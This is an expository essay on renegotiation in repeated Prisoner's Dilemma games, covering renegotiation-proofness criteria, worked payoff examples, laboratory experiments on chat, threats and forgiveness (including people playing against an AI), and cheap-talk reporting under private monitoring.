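The revised version of the study undermines much of this. Dvorak and Fehrler's participants saw their partners' moves through signals that were wrong one time in ten, so the levels of cooperation in the two experiments weren't comparable. Anwar and Georgalos added human pairs who saw each other's moves exactly and chatted before every round. They cooperated in 76% of rounds, compared with 85% for people playing the AI under the same rules. The gap was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to three percentage points in the last three supergames. So there is no sign that people trusted the AI less.

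The finding about strategies also reversed. In the new comparison, tit for tat was the most common strategy against humans, and unconditional cooperation was the most common against the AI. Neither version is very reliable on this point, because the main cooperative strategies differ only after someone has defected, and fewer than one round in six followed a defection when people could chat with the AI.

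Humans chatting with each other before every round typically wrote two-word messages. Only 3% of their messages stated a rule for playing the game, and none threatened punishment. When people had one chat with an AI before the game, 21% of their messages stated a rule and 11% contained a threat. Anwar and Georgalos think this may be because the AI writes long messages about strategy and people reply in the same way.

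They also checked whether players, human or AI, did what they had said. Players who had offered to cooperate if their partner did so kept their word in 94% to 98% of cases. Those who had threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time. Such threats can still deter. In the example game with δ = 0.75, suppose a defection leads to permanent punishment with probability one half and to full forgiveness otherwise. A player who defects once then expects 100 + 0.75 × (0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 360) = 355 points, still fewer than the 360 from cooperating. The threat no longer deters defection if the chance of punishment is below one third.

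Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people felt bound even by promises made to a machine. If people doubt that a chatbot can feel let down, a wish to keep one's word would explain this better than guilt. But their experiment can't show that people felt bound, because cooperation was an equilibrium and the AI usually retaliated, so a selfish player also had good reason to keep a promise. A one-shot game removes that reason, and Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 experiment by Paweł Niszczota and colleagues in which communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games too.

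## Can players talk their way out of punishing each other?

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people who had threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only about half the time. A theoretical reason to expect this when players can keep talking is that, after a defection under grim trigger, both would gain from a fresh start. A player who expects a fresh start gets 100 + 0.75 × 360 = 370 points by defecting once, against 360 for cooperating, so the threat does not deter them.

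The lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) illustrate the problem with a two-round game. In each round the players choose A, B or C. If both choose A, each gets 4 points, but a player who chooses B against A gets 5. Two outcomes are equilibria of a single round: both choosing B, for 3 points each, and both choosing C, for 1 point each.

If the players can talk only at the start, they can agree to play A first, then B if both have kept the agreement and C if somebody has not. Cheating gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so reasonably patient players keep the agreement. If they can also talk before the second round, they will choose B whatever has happened, because C is worse for both. Cheating then goes unpunished, so the players no longer keep the agreement to start with A, and they do worse than if they could talk only once.

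### Which punishments would both players cancel?

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this worry into a test for equilibria, and B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray arrived at the same test independently. A continuation of an equilibrium is the play it prescribes after a particular history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Otherwise, the players could agree to switch from the worse continuation to the better one, since they already regard the better one as credible after a different history.

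Weak renegotiation-proofness rules out only agreements in which one continuation is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because its continuations include mutual cooperation, worth 360 points to each player, and permanent defection, worth 320 to each. Always defect passes because it has only one continuation, so the criterion does not favour cooperation.

Farrell and Maskin describe weak renegotiation-proofness as a compromise about how much the past can matter. If past play had no influence on what players did next, no threat could work and nobody would cooperate. Under subgame perfection, past play can lead to an arrangement that both players dislike. Under weak renegotiation-proofness, who does well and who does badly can depend on past play, but both players can't be made to do badly when they could do better together.

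### Making the defector pay

In notes he circulated in 1983, Farrell conjectured that only permanent mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986, published 1989) disproved this conjecture, which a reviewer of the published version called "spectacularly wrong", by finding punishments that benefit the punisher.

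In the simplest version, a player who defects must do penance by cooperating for one round while the partner defects. Then both go back to cooperating. If the offender defects during the penance, the penance starts again.

To see when this works, use the rescaled payoffs, in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round and mutual defection 0, and multiply each expected total by 1 − δ to turn it into an average per round. An offender about to do penance gets −l now and 1 in every later round, an average of

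v = δ − (1 − δ)l.

The offender could refuse by defecting, which earns 0 this round and leaves the same penance to do in the next, for an average of δv. Accepting is at least as good when v ≥ δv, which means that v must not be negative:

δ ≥ l/(1 + l).

The penance must also be bad enough to deter the defection. A player who defects gets 1 + g in that round and then v, so cooperating is at least as good when

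1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δv.

Substitute for v and divide both sides by 1 − δ. The result is 1 + δ + δl ≥ 1 + g, or

δ ≥ g/(1 + l).

The partner prefers punishing to forgiving at once. Defecting for one period while the player being punished cooperates, then returning to mutual cooperation, gives the partner an average payoff of (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ = 1 + (1 − δ)g, compared with 1 from forgiving at once.

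With S = 70, g and l are both 1 and both conditions require δ to be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.75, the offender averages 0.5 and the partner 1.25, against 1 each for cooperation. The offender would like to skip the penance, but the partner would not, so talking about it gets them nowhere. In points, the options after a defection are:

| What follows a defection | Defector expects | Partner expects | Defector's total, including the 100 from defecting |
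|---|---|---|---|
| **Both forget it** | 360 | 360 | 370 |
| **Both defect for ever** | 320 | 320 | 340 |
| **One round of penance** | 340 | 370 | 355 |
| **Two rounds of penance** | 325 | 377.5 | 344 |

Either length of penance deters defection, since a player who never defects expects 360 points. A three-round penance would be too long, because the offender would expect about 314 points from accepting it, less than the 320 available from defecting forever.

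Kagel's participants, who usually had to compensate the injured side after an early conflict, did something similar. Apologizing doesn't lower a player's payoff, but cooperating with someone who is about to defect does.

### When the defector cannot afford to make amends

With S = 0, l is 8 and the first condition becomes δ ≥ 8/9 ≈ 0.89. The second requires only δ ≥ 1/9. At δ = 0.75 the offender will not accept the penance, because accepting gives 0 + 0.75 × 360 = 270 points and defecting for ever gives 320.

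A cleverer punishment doesn't help. Take the continuation that is worst for the offender and, if several are equally bad, the one the partner likes best. The partner must expect at least 360 points from it, because otherwise both players would prefer to go back to cooperating. Farrell and Maskin's proof implies that the partner must also earn at least 90 points in its first round. If the partner earned less than the punishment's average in that round, the remaining rounds would be better for the partner than the whole punishment. They couldn't also be better for the offender, or both players would agree to skip ahead to them. So they would be just as bad for the offender and better for the partner, which contradicts our choice of the continuation the partner likes best.

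To earn 90 points in a round, the partner needs the offender to cooperate. The partner cannot also cooperate, because the offender could then defect, take 100 points, and face only the same punishment again. So the offender has to cooperate alone and earn nothing instead of 80 points.

Any player can guarantee 80 points a round by defecting, so the partner must average at least 80 in later rounds. The offender can then average at most about 91, by exploiting the partner in one round out of nine and cooperating in the rest. That is 11 points a round above the guaranteed 80, or about 33 points over the three later rounds the players expect, so no promise of better treatment later can make up for the 80 points the offender loses now.

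Farrell and Maskin allow players to randomize and assume that each can see the probabilities the other used. Even then, the offender would have to cooperate at least half the time for the partner to average 90. The offender would lose an expected 40 points by doing so, which is still more than 33.

If players do not randomize, the same argument rules out every agreement that gives them more than 80 points a round. Permanent defection is then the only weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium in the example game with S = 0, and Farrell's original conjecture holds for this game.

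This conflicts with a remark by Farrell and Maskin (1989) in a companion note, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can survive renegotiation at exactly the values of δ that make it a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The remark is true for the payoffs in their longer paper, where g and l are both one half, and for the example game with S = 70. It isn't true when S is 0, because grim trigger then needs a δ of only 0.5, while surviving renegotiation needs a higher one. A low S makes a promise riskier to believe. It also makes a broken promise harder to repair, even when players fully trust each other about future play.

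The difficulty goes away if players are patient enough. Farrell and Maskin's main theorem says which payoffs can survive when δ is close to one. For each player, there must be a pair of moves that does two things:

- It holds that player below the agreed payoff, even if the player responds as well as possible.
- It gives the other player at least the agreed payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, having the offender cooperate while the partner defects works as a punishment for every agreement, so all the payoffs that the folk theorem allows are still possible. (*A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) corrected an error in a step of the proof, and the conditions still hold.) *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) applies the same principle, that the punisher must do at least as well as if nobody had deviated, to repeated games in which the stage game involves cheap talk.

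Other games offer fewer punishments of this kind. Two firms that choose how much to produce can share the monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they compete on price, each must get almost a third, because it is hard to hurt a rival on price without also hurting oneself. In a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same thing, only the equilibrium of the single game survives.

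### Rival definitions

A player may also want to switch to an arrangement that the current equilibrium doesn't contain. Farrell and Maskin call a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. With S = 70, always defect fails this test because the penance equilibrium gives both players more. The penance equilibrium passes because even during the penance, when the payoffs are 340 and 370, no feasible arrangement would give both players more.

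For very patient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strongly renegotiation-proof payoffs are exactly the efficient ones. This predicts cooperation in a broad sense, but not how the players will divide the gains. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost every two-player game, patient players have an efficient equilibrium that is at least weakly renegotiation-proof. Strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria don't always exist. Farrell and Maskin report that patient firms competing on price have none.

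Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, objects to a different part of the argument. When two players are punishing each other, one may suggest starting again under the old rules. But those rules include the punishment they are about to cancel, so the next defection would lead to the same suggestion. Pearce assumes that players see this and don't switch to an agreement they would later want to restart. He therefore lets an equilibrium contain punishments that hurt both players. According to Farrell and Maskin, he found that the loss from renegotiation disappears as δ approaches one.

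On this view, grim trigger is still vulnerable to renegotiation when S is 70, because the players could switch to the penance equilibrium, which they never both have a reason to restart.

Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, consider symmetric games and assume that the players have equal bargaining power. A player can object to a low continuation payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement always gives every player more, whatever the history. This rules out one-sided penance in the example game with S = 70. A player about to do penance expects 340 points and can point to an agreement in which both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then cooperate again. That agreement never gives anyone less than 80 + 60 + 0.5625 × 360 = 342.5 points. It also deters defection, which would earn 100 + 0.75 × 342.5 ≈ 357 points, less than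 the 360 from cooperating. One round of mutual defection is too short, because defecting would then earn 362.5. If the players can toss a coin to decide when to stop, they can soften the punishment until it leaves each of them with about 347.

Their 1993 published version shows that, under modest assumptions, both players do equally well after every history in such an equilibrium, whereas in van Damme's solution one player loses and the other gains.

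When S is 0 and δ is 0.75, weak renegotiation-proofness rules out steady cooperation. Under the equal-bargaining-power rule, cooperation survives just as it does when S is 70, because neither player has to cooperate alone and so S doesn't affect the calculation. The two approaches make different assumptions about whether players who have just been through a round of mutual defection will go through a second one when they could talk and stop.

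Farrell and Maskin report that, in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with intermediate values of δ, only cyclic behaviour satisfies Bernheim and Ray's own stronger definition. Ray's notes include a lending example with a similar cycle, in which loans shrink step by step to a minimum, jump back up, and shrink again.

Distrust may also limit renegotiation. Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that a player who has cheated once will have trouble convincing anyone of a new promise, and shows that this can allow much more cooperation in some games than Farrell and Maskin's approach does. The example game with S = 0 suggests why, since a player there needs to be 80% sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating again, and someone who has just been betrayed may well be less sure than that. The punishment would then continue because the betrayed player doesn't believe the new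 promise, even though both would gain from returning to cooperation.

Geir Asheim's 1989 account, as Farrell and Maskin summarise it, relies on a social norm that either player can invoke at any time. A victim could pretend to accept an apology, defect on the trusting offender, and then insist on returning to the norm. Under the norm, neither player would be punished for this, because both failed to carry out the prescribed punishment. An offender who expects this won't ask for forgiveness.

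### What happens if someone says no?

Most of these definitions assume that players find and accept any improvement open to them, without modelling the conversation. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this leaves out what happens when a player rejects a proposal. In their model, after each round there is some chance that one player gets to propose a plan for the rest of the game, which the other accepts or rejects. They also require players to carry out any accepted proposal. Without this rule, players could ignore all proposals, as in a babbling equilibrium, and talk would have no effect.

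After a rejected proposal, play can continue in a way that rewards the player who refused and penalises the one who proposed. In the example game with S = 70, if both players are due to defect for two rounds after a defection, each expects 342.5 points. One could propose cooperating at once, which would give each 360. But if the proposer must do one round of penance after a refusal, the partner gets 370 by refusing and the proposer gets 340, so the proposer does better by keeping quiet. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding someone who exposes a bribe. The bribe would have benefited both parties, but the person offering it has reason to fear a refusal.

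The two rounds of mutual defection fail Farrell and Maskin's weak test because both players would rather cooperate, but they can still hold up when players actually propose renegotiating. Safronov and Strulovici conclude that the weak test, which others had treated as a minimum requirement, excludes too much. In *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (2017), they find that the folk theorem still holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma with renegotiation when players are very patient. Where players' interests coincide more closely, renegotiation rules out many inefficient outcomes, and if both players have the same favourite outcome, it rules out all others.

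In this model, therefore, very patient players who can talk can still sustain cooperation, but they can also remain stuck in permanent defection, because a norm can penalise whoever first suggests cooperating.

At δ = 0.75 and S = 0, this protection fails. Nobody will cooperate alone, for the reason given above, so two players who don't randomize always get equal payoffs, and there is no way to reward a refusal. Anyone who gets the chance to propose cooperation will do so, and the partner will accept, so a punishment lasts only until the next chance to talk.

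How often can they talk before this undermines cooperation? Let q be the chance that a proposal is possible after any given round, and suppose that both players defect until then. In rescaled average payoffs, a player who has just defected expects

W = q + (1 − q) × 0.75W, so W = q/(0.25 + 0.75q).

Cooperating is the better choice if 1 ≥ 0.25 × 2 + 0.75W, so W can be at most two thirds and q at most one third. These players can therefore sustain cooperation if they talk only before the game, or occasionally during it, but not if they can renegotiate after every round. With S = 70, they can sustain it however often they talk.

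Safronov and Strulovici have since looked for a rule that gives sharper predictions. Under the rule described in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025), players always return to efficient cooperation when they get the chance to talk, and they use the shortest punishment that still deters cheating. For two firms competing on price, this leads to essentially one way of dividing the profit. Safronov says the rule has no such effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because players there don't need a wasteful punishment. Patient players don't need one, but players in the example game with S = 0 and δ = 0.75 do.

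### Bargaining with money

Players can reward a refusal only if they treat a breakdown differently depending on who caused it. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) rules this out by assuming that what players do after failing to agree doesn't depend on how the talks broke down. In its model, players negotiate at the start of each round and can pay each other. If they fail to agree, nobody pays, and they follow a fallback plan for that round that may be bad for both. If they agree, they choose the best plan available and split the gain over the fallback according to their bargaining power.

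An earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, applies this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its method also works for the example game. Let S be 70 and let the players have equal bargaining power. After a defection, the fallback plan is for the offender to cooperate while the partner defects. An offender who might refuse must expect some improvement later, and with that included the fallback is worth 335 points to the offender and 375 to the partner. Cooperating at once is worth 720 points in total, 10 more than the fallback, and the players split the extra points equally. So the offender pays the partner 20 points and they cooperate immediately, which gives the offender 340 points and the partner 380. Nobody has to carry out a punishment, and defecting earns only 100 + 0.75 × 340 = 355 points, less than the 360 from continued cooperation.

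With S = 0, the offender gives up 80 points by cooperating alone, and the partner has to promise as much in return later. But the partner gains only 20 points from defecting on a cooperator, so the fallback no longer favours the partner, who has no leverage to demand compensation. If the players have equal bargaining power, no other fallback plan does better, and they are left with mutual defection however patient they are. The draft avoids this case by assuming that, compared with mutual defection, a lone defector gains more than a lone cooperator loses.

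Patience thus solves the problem of S = 0 in van Damme's equilibrium and in Safronov and Strulovici's model, but not in Miller and Watson's. The difference comes from assumptions about how players interpret each other's words and silences. Miller and Watson (2023) show in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* that adding bargaining procedures to a model without such assumptions doesn't change the set of equilibrium payoffs. For example, ultimatum offers make no difference if players are free to ignore what an offer means.

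## Do people in experiments use talk to cancel punishments?

According to renegotiation theory, players who can talk after a defection will agree to forget it, and players who foresee this will defect more from the start. The Prisoner's Dilemma is often a poor test of whether they defect more. An offender can make amends by cooperating for a round while the other player defects, and where this penance works, cooperation survives however often the players talk. For example, in Anwar and Georgalos's game, g was 0.54 and l was 1.31, so a one-round penance works at any δ above 0.57, and δ was 0.80. The theory therefore did not predict that extra chats would reduce cooperation, and they did not reduce it.

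Weak renegotiation-proofness rules out no equilibrium outcome of interest in laboratory price competition between two firms, because laboratory prices have a smallest unit. If firms can set any price and don't randomize, only competitive pricing is weakly renegotiation-proof, but Andersson (2008), in *Bargaining and Communication in Games*, showed that this result depends on prices being infinitely divisible. Some experimenters have therefore used shorter games, in which the theory makes a clearer prediction.

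### Promises that players can reopen

In *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (2012), Andersson and Erik Wengström used a game with two stages. Players can cooperate in the first stage as part of an equilibrium if they threaten to punish cheating in the second, but the punishment hurts them both. Some participants could send messages from a limited set only before the first stage, while others could also send them between the stages. If people renegotiate to avoid the punishment, the second group has no credible threat and shouldn't cooperate in the first stage.

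Messages before the game raised cooperation significantly when participants couldn't talk again. The effect was significantly smaller when they could. Renegotiation theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it implies that the messages should have no effect when participants can talk again.

An earlier account of the experiment, in the doctoral thesis *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk* (Wengström, 2007), came closer to that. There, early messages had a significant effect only when participants had no second chance to talk. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it sounds, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects don't reliably differ. The published article compares the two effects directly.

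### The same test with free chat

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, got the opposite result when people could write what they liked. They used the two-period pricing game from their later study of menus and chat, in which undercutting pays unless both players then switch to low prices. The second-period payoffs to a player are:

| | Partner sets low price | Partner sets medium price | Partner sets high price |
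|---|---|---|---|
| **Player sets low price** | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| **Player sets medium price** | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| **Player sets high price** | 4 | 4 | 120 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to charge the same price at any of the three levels, and both prefer the high one. Unlike the example game with S = 70, this game has no equilibrium that punishes the offender and rewards the victim. Both players lose 90 points if they switch to low prices. If they can talk before the second period, they should therefore agree on high prices whatever happened in the first, and so nobody should collude in the first period.

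Cooper and Kühn recruited 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University, who played the game 20 times with changing partners. Nobody could talk in the first ten games, and by the tenth, 86% were setting the low price in the first period and 4% the high one. After that, some participants still couldn't talk, some could propose first-period prices from a menu, and some had a longer menu that also covered the second period. The other two groups could chat freely, one only before the first period and the other before each period.

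In the last game, 12% of participants with the longer menu chose the high price in the first period, compared with 72% of those with one free chat. Those who could chat before both periods colluded even more often, and their collusion never declined. All the differences between treatments were statistically significant. However, Cooper and Kühn ran only three sessions of each treatment, and their tests accounted for repeated choices by the same person but not for what people in a session learn from each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tests suggest.

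With one chat, collusion fell for several games and then recovered, and threats seem to explain the recovery. Participants who received an explicit threat to set the low price were about 26 percentage points less likely to cheat on an agreement, while receiving a promise to be trustworthy had no detectable effect. Those who sent such threats were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent such promises 19 points. The figures for senders may only show that people who intend to keep an agreement write differently, but that can't explain the effect of receiving a threat.

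Threats from the longer menu failed because nine in ten of them used the medium price as the punishment, which is too mild to deter undercutting. In the free chats, every explicit threat was to charge the low price.

### Forgiveness without more cheating

The most direct evidence on renegotiation is what happened after somebody cheated. The table compares the two groups with free chat. A victim is someone who kept an agreement to set high prices but whose partner broke it.

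| | Chat before the first period only | Chat before both periods |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations before the first period with an explicit threat** | 14% | 2% |
| **Victims who set the high price in the second period** | 45% | 65% |
| **The same, in the last five games** | 39% | 75% |
| **Average gain from cheating, first two games with chat** | 31 points | 10 points |
| **Average gain from cheating, late in the session** | 12 points | 35 points |

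As the theory predicted, people used the second chat to cancel punishments, though they did not always succeed. After one player had cheated, somebody proposed high prices in 89% of conversations, and 64% of those pairs then set them. When nobody proposed high prices, 14% of pairs set them.

Some victims may have refused because they distrusted their partner, not because they wanted to punish. In the second period, the high price is a better choice than the medium one only if a player is at least 78% sure that the partner will choose it too, and a partner who has just broken an agreement doesn't inspire that much confidence. Rabin's idea that people have trouble believing a cheater's new promise would explain these failures. It may also explain why 55% of victims who couldn't talk again abandoned the high price.

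Subjects also had the incentive to cheat that the theory predicts. If 65% of victims forgive, an undercutter earns 114 points from undercutting, then sets the high price and earns 120 with probability 0.65 and 4 otherwise. The expected total is about 193 points over both periods, compared with 180 from keeping the agreement. Late in the sessions, cheating on an agreement earned 35 points more on average than keeping it, yet collusion stayed high.

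Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second chat also let victims tell off the people who had cheated them. 73% of victims did so, often swearing, and one wrote "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". A reproach doesn't lower the sender's payoff, and renegotiation can't undo it. If people dislike being told off, they have a reason to keep agreements even when they expect to be forgiven.

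There is little direct evidence for this. Of the 76 participants in that group, 20 were reproached. These 20 broke 49% of their agreements overall and 52% of those they made after a reproach, so reproaches didn't reform them. The other 56 broke only 2%. But Cooper and Kühn sorted people by whether they had ever been reproached, and since most victims complained, the 56 were bound to include few cheaters. Cooper and Kühn infer that the 56 feared reproach from how often those participants reproached others, and they call this an educated guess.

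I still find the explanation plausible, because something about the second chat other than the points kept people honest. The effect of vague threats is another small piece of evidence. Receiving a threat that named no punishment reduced cheating by about 25 percentage points in the group with two chats, but had no effect in the group with one. A vague threat makes more sense when the sender will have a chance to be unpleasant.

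Reproach might also explain why Andersson and Wengström found the opposite, since their participants couldn't write freely. Cooper and Kühn added a fixed message between the periods to their longer menu, and collusion didn't change. This is a weak test, though, because collusion in the menu treatment was already collapsing without renegotiation, which therefore had little room to reduce it further.

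They also doubt that the result carries over to business. Managers may see undercutting a rival as part of the game, much as poker players see bluffing, and may care more about their colleagues' opinion than about a competitor's anger.

### A test with no fixed end

In 2013 Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti published a test that used an indefinitely repeated game instead of two stages. Two partners each chose how much effort to put into a joint project. More effort made success more likely, but neither partner saw the other's effort, only whether the project succeeded. A project can fail by bad luck even when both partners work hard, so players have to punish some failures that nobody caused to deter shirking.

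Participants could talk only through a structured procedure, which let them agree on what to do now and what to do after a success or a failure. These agreements were not binding, and the procedure gave participants no way to apologize or reproach each other.

The test compared a game with two effort levels to one with an added medium level. With two levels, a renegotiation-proof equilibrium in Pearce's sense can include high effort. When medium effort is added, it becomes the highest level such an equilibrium can include. Medium effort can be sustained with a milder punishment, so a player facing the harsher punishment that high effort requires could propose an agreement under which no one is ever punished so severely. Participants rarely chose medium effort when it was available.

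The theory did better in a second comparison. When the payoffs changed so that the criterion called for short punishments, forgiving strategies became more common among the people who cooperated. So the criterion described how people punished more accurately than how much they tried to cooperate, and Cooper and Kühn found roughly the same. Because the test varied the payoffs and not the chance to talk, it can show whether players chose the agreements that the criterion selects, but not whether they cancelled a punishment by talking.

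### Are two stages a fair stand-in?

A two-stage game suits this research because it is quick to play and the theory gives one prediction instead of several. But the threat in the second stage has to feel real to the players.

*Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) compared four ways of simulating an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which participants could not talk. In the main part of the experiment, T was 48, R was 40, P was 20, S was 12 and δ was 0.75. In one version, participants played four rounds with shrinking payoffs, then made a single choice between grim trigger and always defect for the rest of the game. As they gained experience, that choice stopped depending on earlier play. Cooperation in the earlier rounds looked like cooperation in a game with a known end. In the three versions that ended at random, behaviour was consistent with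 people responding to future rewards and punishments.

Their payoffs may be part of the reason. In the final choice, a player who was at least 13% sure that the partner would choose grim trigger did better by choosing it too. Cooperating was so safe that punishing a past defector would have lowered the punisher's own payoff. In Cooper and Kühn's second period, a player had to be at least 78% sure that the partner would set the high price to do better by setting it too, and victims did change their behaviour. Among participants with one chat, 97% set the high price in the second period when partners had kept the agreement, against 45% when partners had broken it.

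In their 2016 follow-up, Cooper and Kühn also lengthened the game to three periods. The first two differed only in the scale of the payoffs, to make the link between them easier to see. First-period cooperation hardly changed, and participants again made later choices depend on earlier ones. This is good evidence that their game contains real threats, but it doesn't show whether people renegotiate in the same way when many more rounds remain and a pair that keeps forgiving can expect to be cheated again.

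### Which prediction would separate the explanations?

Studies of repeated chat in longer games can't show by themselves whether people use talk to cancel punishments. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that people cooperated more steadily and became more lenient and forgiving when they could talk before every round. But their participants often saw their partners' actions through noisy signals. Someone who let a bad signal pass after a conversation may have cancelled a deserved punishment, or may have learned that the partner never defected. High cooperation with repeated talk therefore doesn't show whether the threats behind it were credible.

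A cleaner test would look at cooperation in the first round, before anyone has anything to forgive or explain, in a game where players see each other's moves exactly, such as the example game at δ = 0.75. In that game, penance is worthwhile for an offender when S is 70 but not when S is 0. Renegotiation theory therefore predicts that moving from one chat to a chat before every round will reduce first-round cooperation only when S is 0. If talk works mainly by reassuring people, the extra chats shouldn't reduce cooperation in either version.

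Andres varied S but allowed only one chat, and Anwar and Georgalos varied the timing of chat but kept the payoffs fixed. An experiment that varied both would also need to account for reproach, which could hide the effect of renegotiation, as it may have done for Cooper and Kühn. One way would be to let everybody chat freely before the first round and then let some pairs communicate only through a button that proposes a fresh start. If those pairs cooperated less from the beginning than pairs with no button, the difference would be hard to explain except by players realizing that the button made their threats less credible.

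## Is talk necessary when players see each other's actions only through noise?

When both players see every past move, neither has private information about those moves to share, so talk can only influence which equilibrium they reach. If each player instead gets a private, unreliable signal of the other's move, they have information to exchange. Talk can then make cooperation an equilibrium in games where permanent defection would otherwise be the only one.

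### What each player sees

In game theory, "monitoring" means whatever players learn about each other's past actions. Under perfect monitoring, each player sees exactly what the other did, as the students in Andres's experiment did.

Under public monitoring, both players see the same noisy signal, such as the success or failure of the joint project in Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti's experiment.

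Under private monitoring, each player gets a noisy signal that the other does not see. In the standard example, described by George Stigler in 1964, two firms have agreed to keep prices high, but either can offer customers secret discounts. Each firm sees only its own sales, which may fall because the rival cheated or because demand was weak.

Public noise lowers the payoffs from cooperation, but players can still use trigger strategies. Suppose two partners have agreed to stop working hard after a failure. When the project fails, each may be sure that the other did work hard, but stopping is still the best reply because each knows that the other also saw the failure and will stop. Talk adds little here. It doesn't change the set of equilibrium payoffs when players base their strategies on the public signals, provided that players who can't talk still share a random draw, as Awaya and Krishna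 (2019) point out in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*.

### Why grim trigger unravels

Suppose that in the example game with S = 70 and δ = 0.75, you get a private signal of your partner's move after each round, and this signal is wrong one time in a hundred. Your partner gets a similar signal about you. The errors are independent, and neither of you learns your points until the game ends.

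Suppose you and your partner both plan to follow grim trigger, and after the first round you get a signal that your partner defected. Grim trigger starts with cooperation, so you know the signal is wrong. Your partner has almost certainly had a good signal about you and is about to cooperate again. If you start punishing, you get 100 points once and then 80 a round, about 340 in total. If you ignore the signal and go on as before, you expect about 357, so you ignore it.

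Your partner would do the same, so a player who actually defects in the first round goes unpunished. Grim trigger is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though the signals are 99% accurate.

Bad signals are more ambiguous in later rounds. After several good rounds, a bad signal could be an error, or it could be correct because your partner may have received a wrong signal about you one round earlier and begun to punish you. Each explanation requires one error, so they are about equally likely. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty of these games to this lack of common information.

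### Cooperating silently when signals are nearly exact

A player will punish after a bad signal only if a real defection could plausibly explain it. Obara's *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (1999), which extends work by Tadashi Sekiguchi, meets this condition by having each player choose at random, before the first round, between grim trigger and always defect. Some players then defect from the start, and a bad first signal almost certainly comes from one of them.

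The probability of grim trigger must equal p* so that both strategies are equally good. In the example game p* is only one third, so two thirds of players would defect from the start. The scheme also fails later. A bad signal after several good rounds leaves you about 50% sure that your partner is still cooperating, and since that is more than one third, you would rather keep cooperating than punish.

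The players can fix this by treating the odd and even rounds as two separate games. The next round of the same game then occurs with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56, which raises p* to 0.78. As a result, 78% of players start with grim trigger, and a 50% belief is low enough to make punishing worthwhile. When signals are almost exact, each player averages about 87 points a round, compared with 90 for full cooperation. A high p* usually makes cooperation harder, but here it also makes players more willing to punish, which cooperation requires.

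Other economists have built equilibria in which it doesn't matter what a player thinks the partner has seen. In two 2002 papers, one by Michele Piccione and one by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, players randomize so that the partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. Breitmoser's semi-grim equilibrium works on the same principle. When private signals are almost exact, such strategies give a folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma without any talk.

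### Making honest reports worthwhile

Talk is a more direct solution. If players announce their signals after every round, both can base punishments on these public announcements. But the announcements are cheap talk, and the player who makes them has a stake in what follows.

Suppose whether your partner is punished depends on your report of the signal you saw. If a bad report leads to mutual defection, you lose points too, so you will hide bad signals. If it leads to a round of penance by your partner, you expect 370 points instead of 360, so you will invent bad signals. Your report is trustworthy only if you expect the same number of points whatever you say.

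The two players in the example game could arrange this with a lottery. After a bad report, they do one round of penance with probability 0.64, and otherwise both defect for two rounds. Ignoring errors during the punishment, the reporter expects 360 points, the same as after a good report, and the accused expects about 341. Nobody receives the 19 points the accused loses, and after a false alarm the accused loses them despite having cooperated.

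Groups of three or more can give what an accused player loses to someone who made no report. They can also compare reports, since if two players watch a third and only one of them lies about what they saw, their announcements will disagree. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, proved that if at least two others observe each player, public announcements are enough for very patient players to reach every payoff above what each can guarantee alone.

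Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, and Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studied players who have only noisy signals of others' actions to report. Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems in which players reveal their signals voluntarily. Compte proved a folk theorem for three or more players, with payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium, and showed that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

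Compte delays the reports, which reduces the payoff lost to false alarms. In a simplified example, a signal is bad 20% of the time after cooperation and 80% of the time after defection, and defecting gains 10 points. If players report every round, a bad report must lower the accused player's payoff by 10/0.6 ≈ 17 points to deter defection. A player who cooperates still gets a bad report one round in five, and so loses an average of 3.3 points a round.

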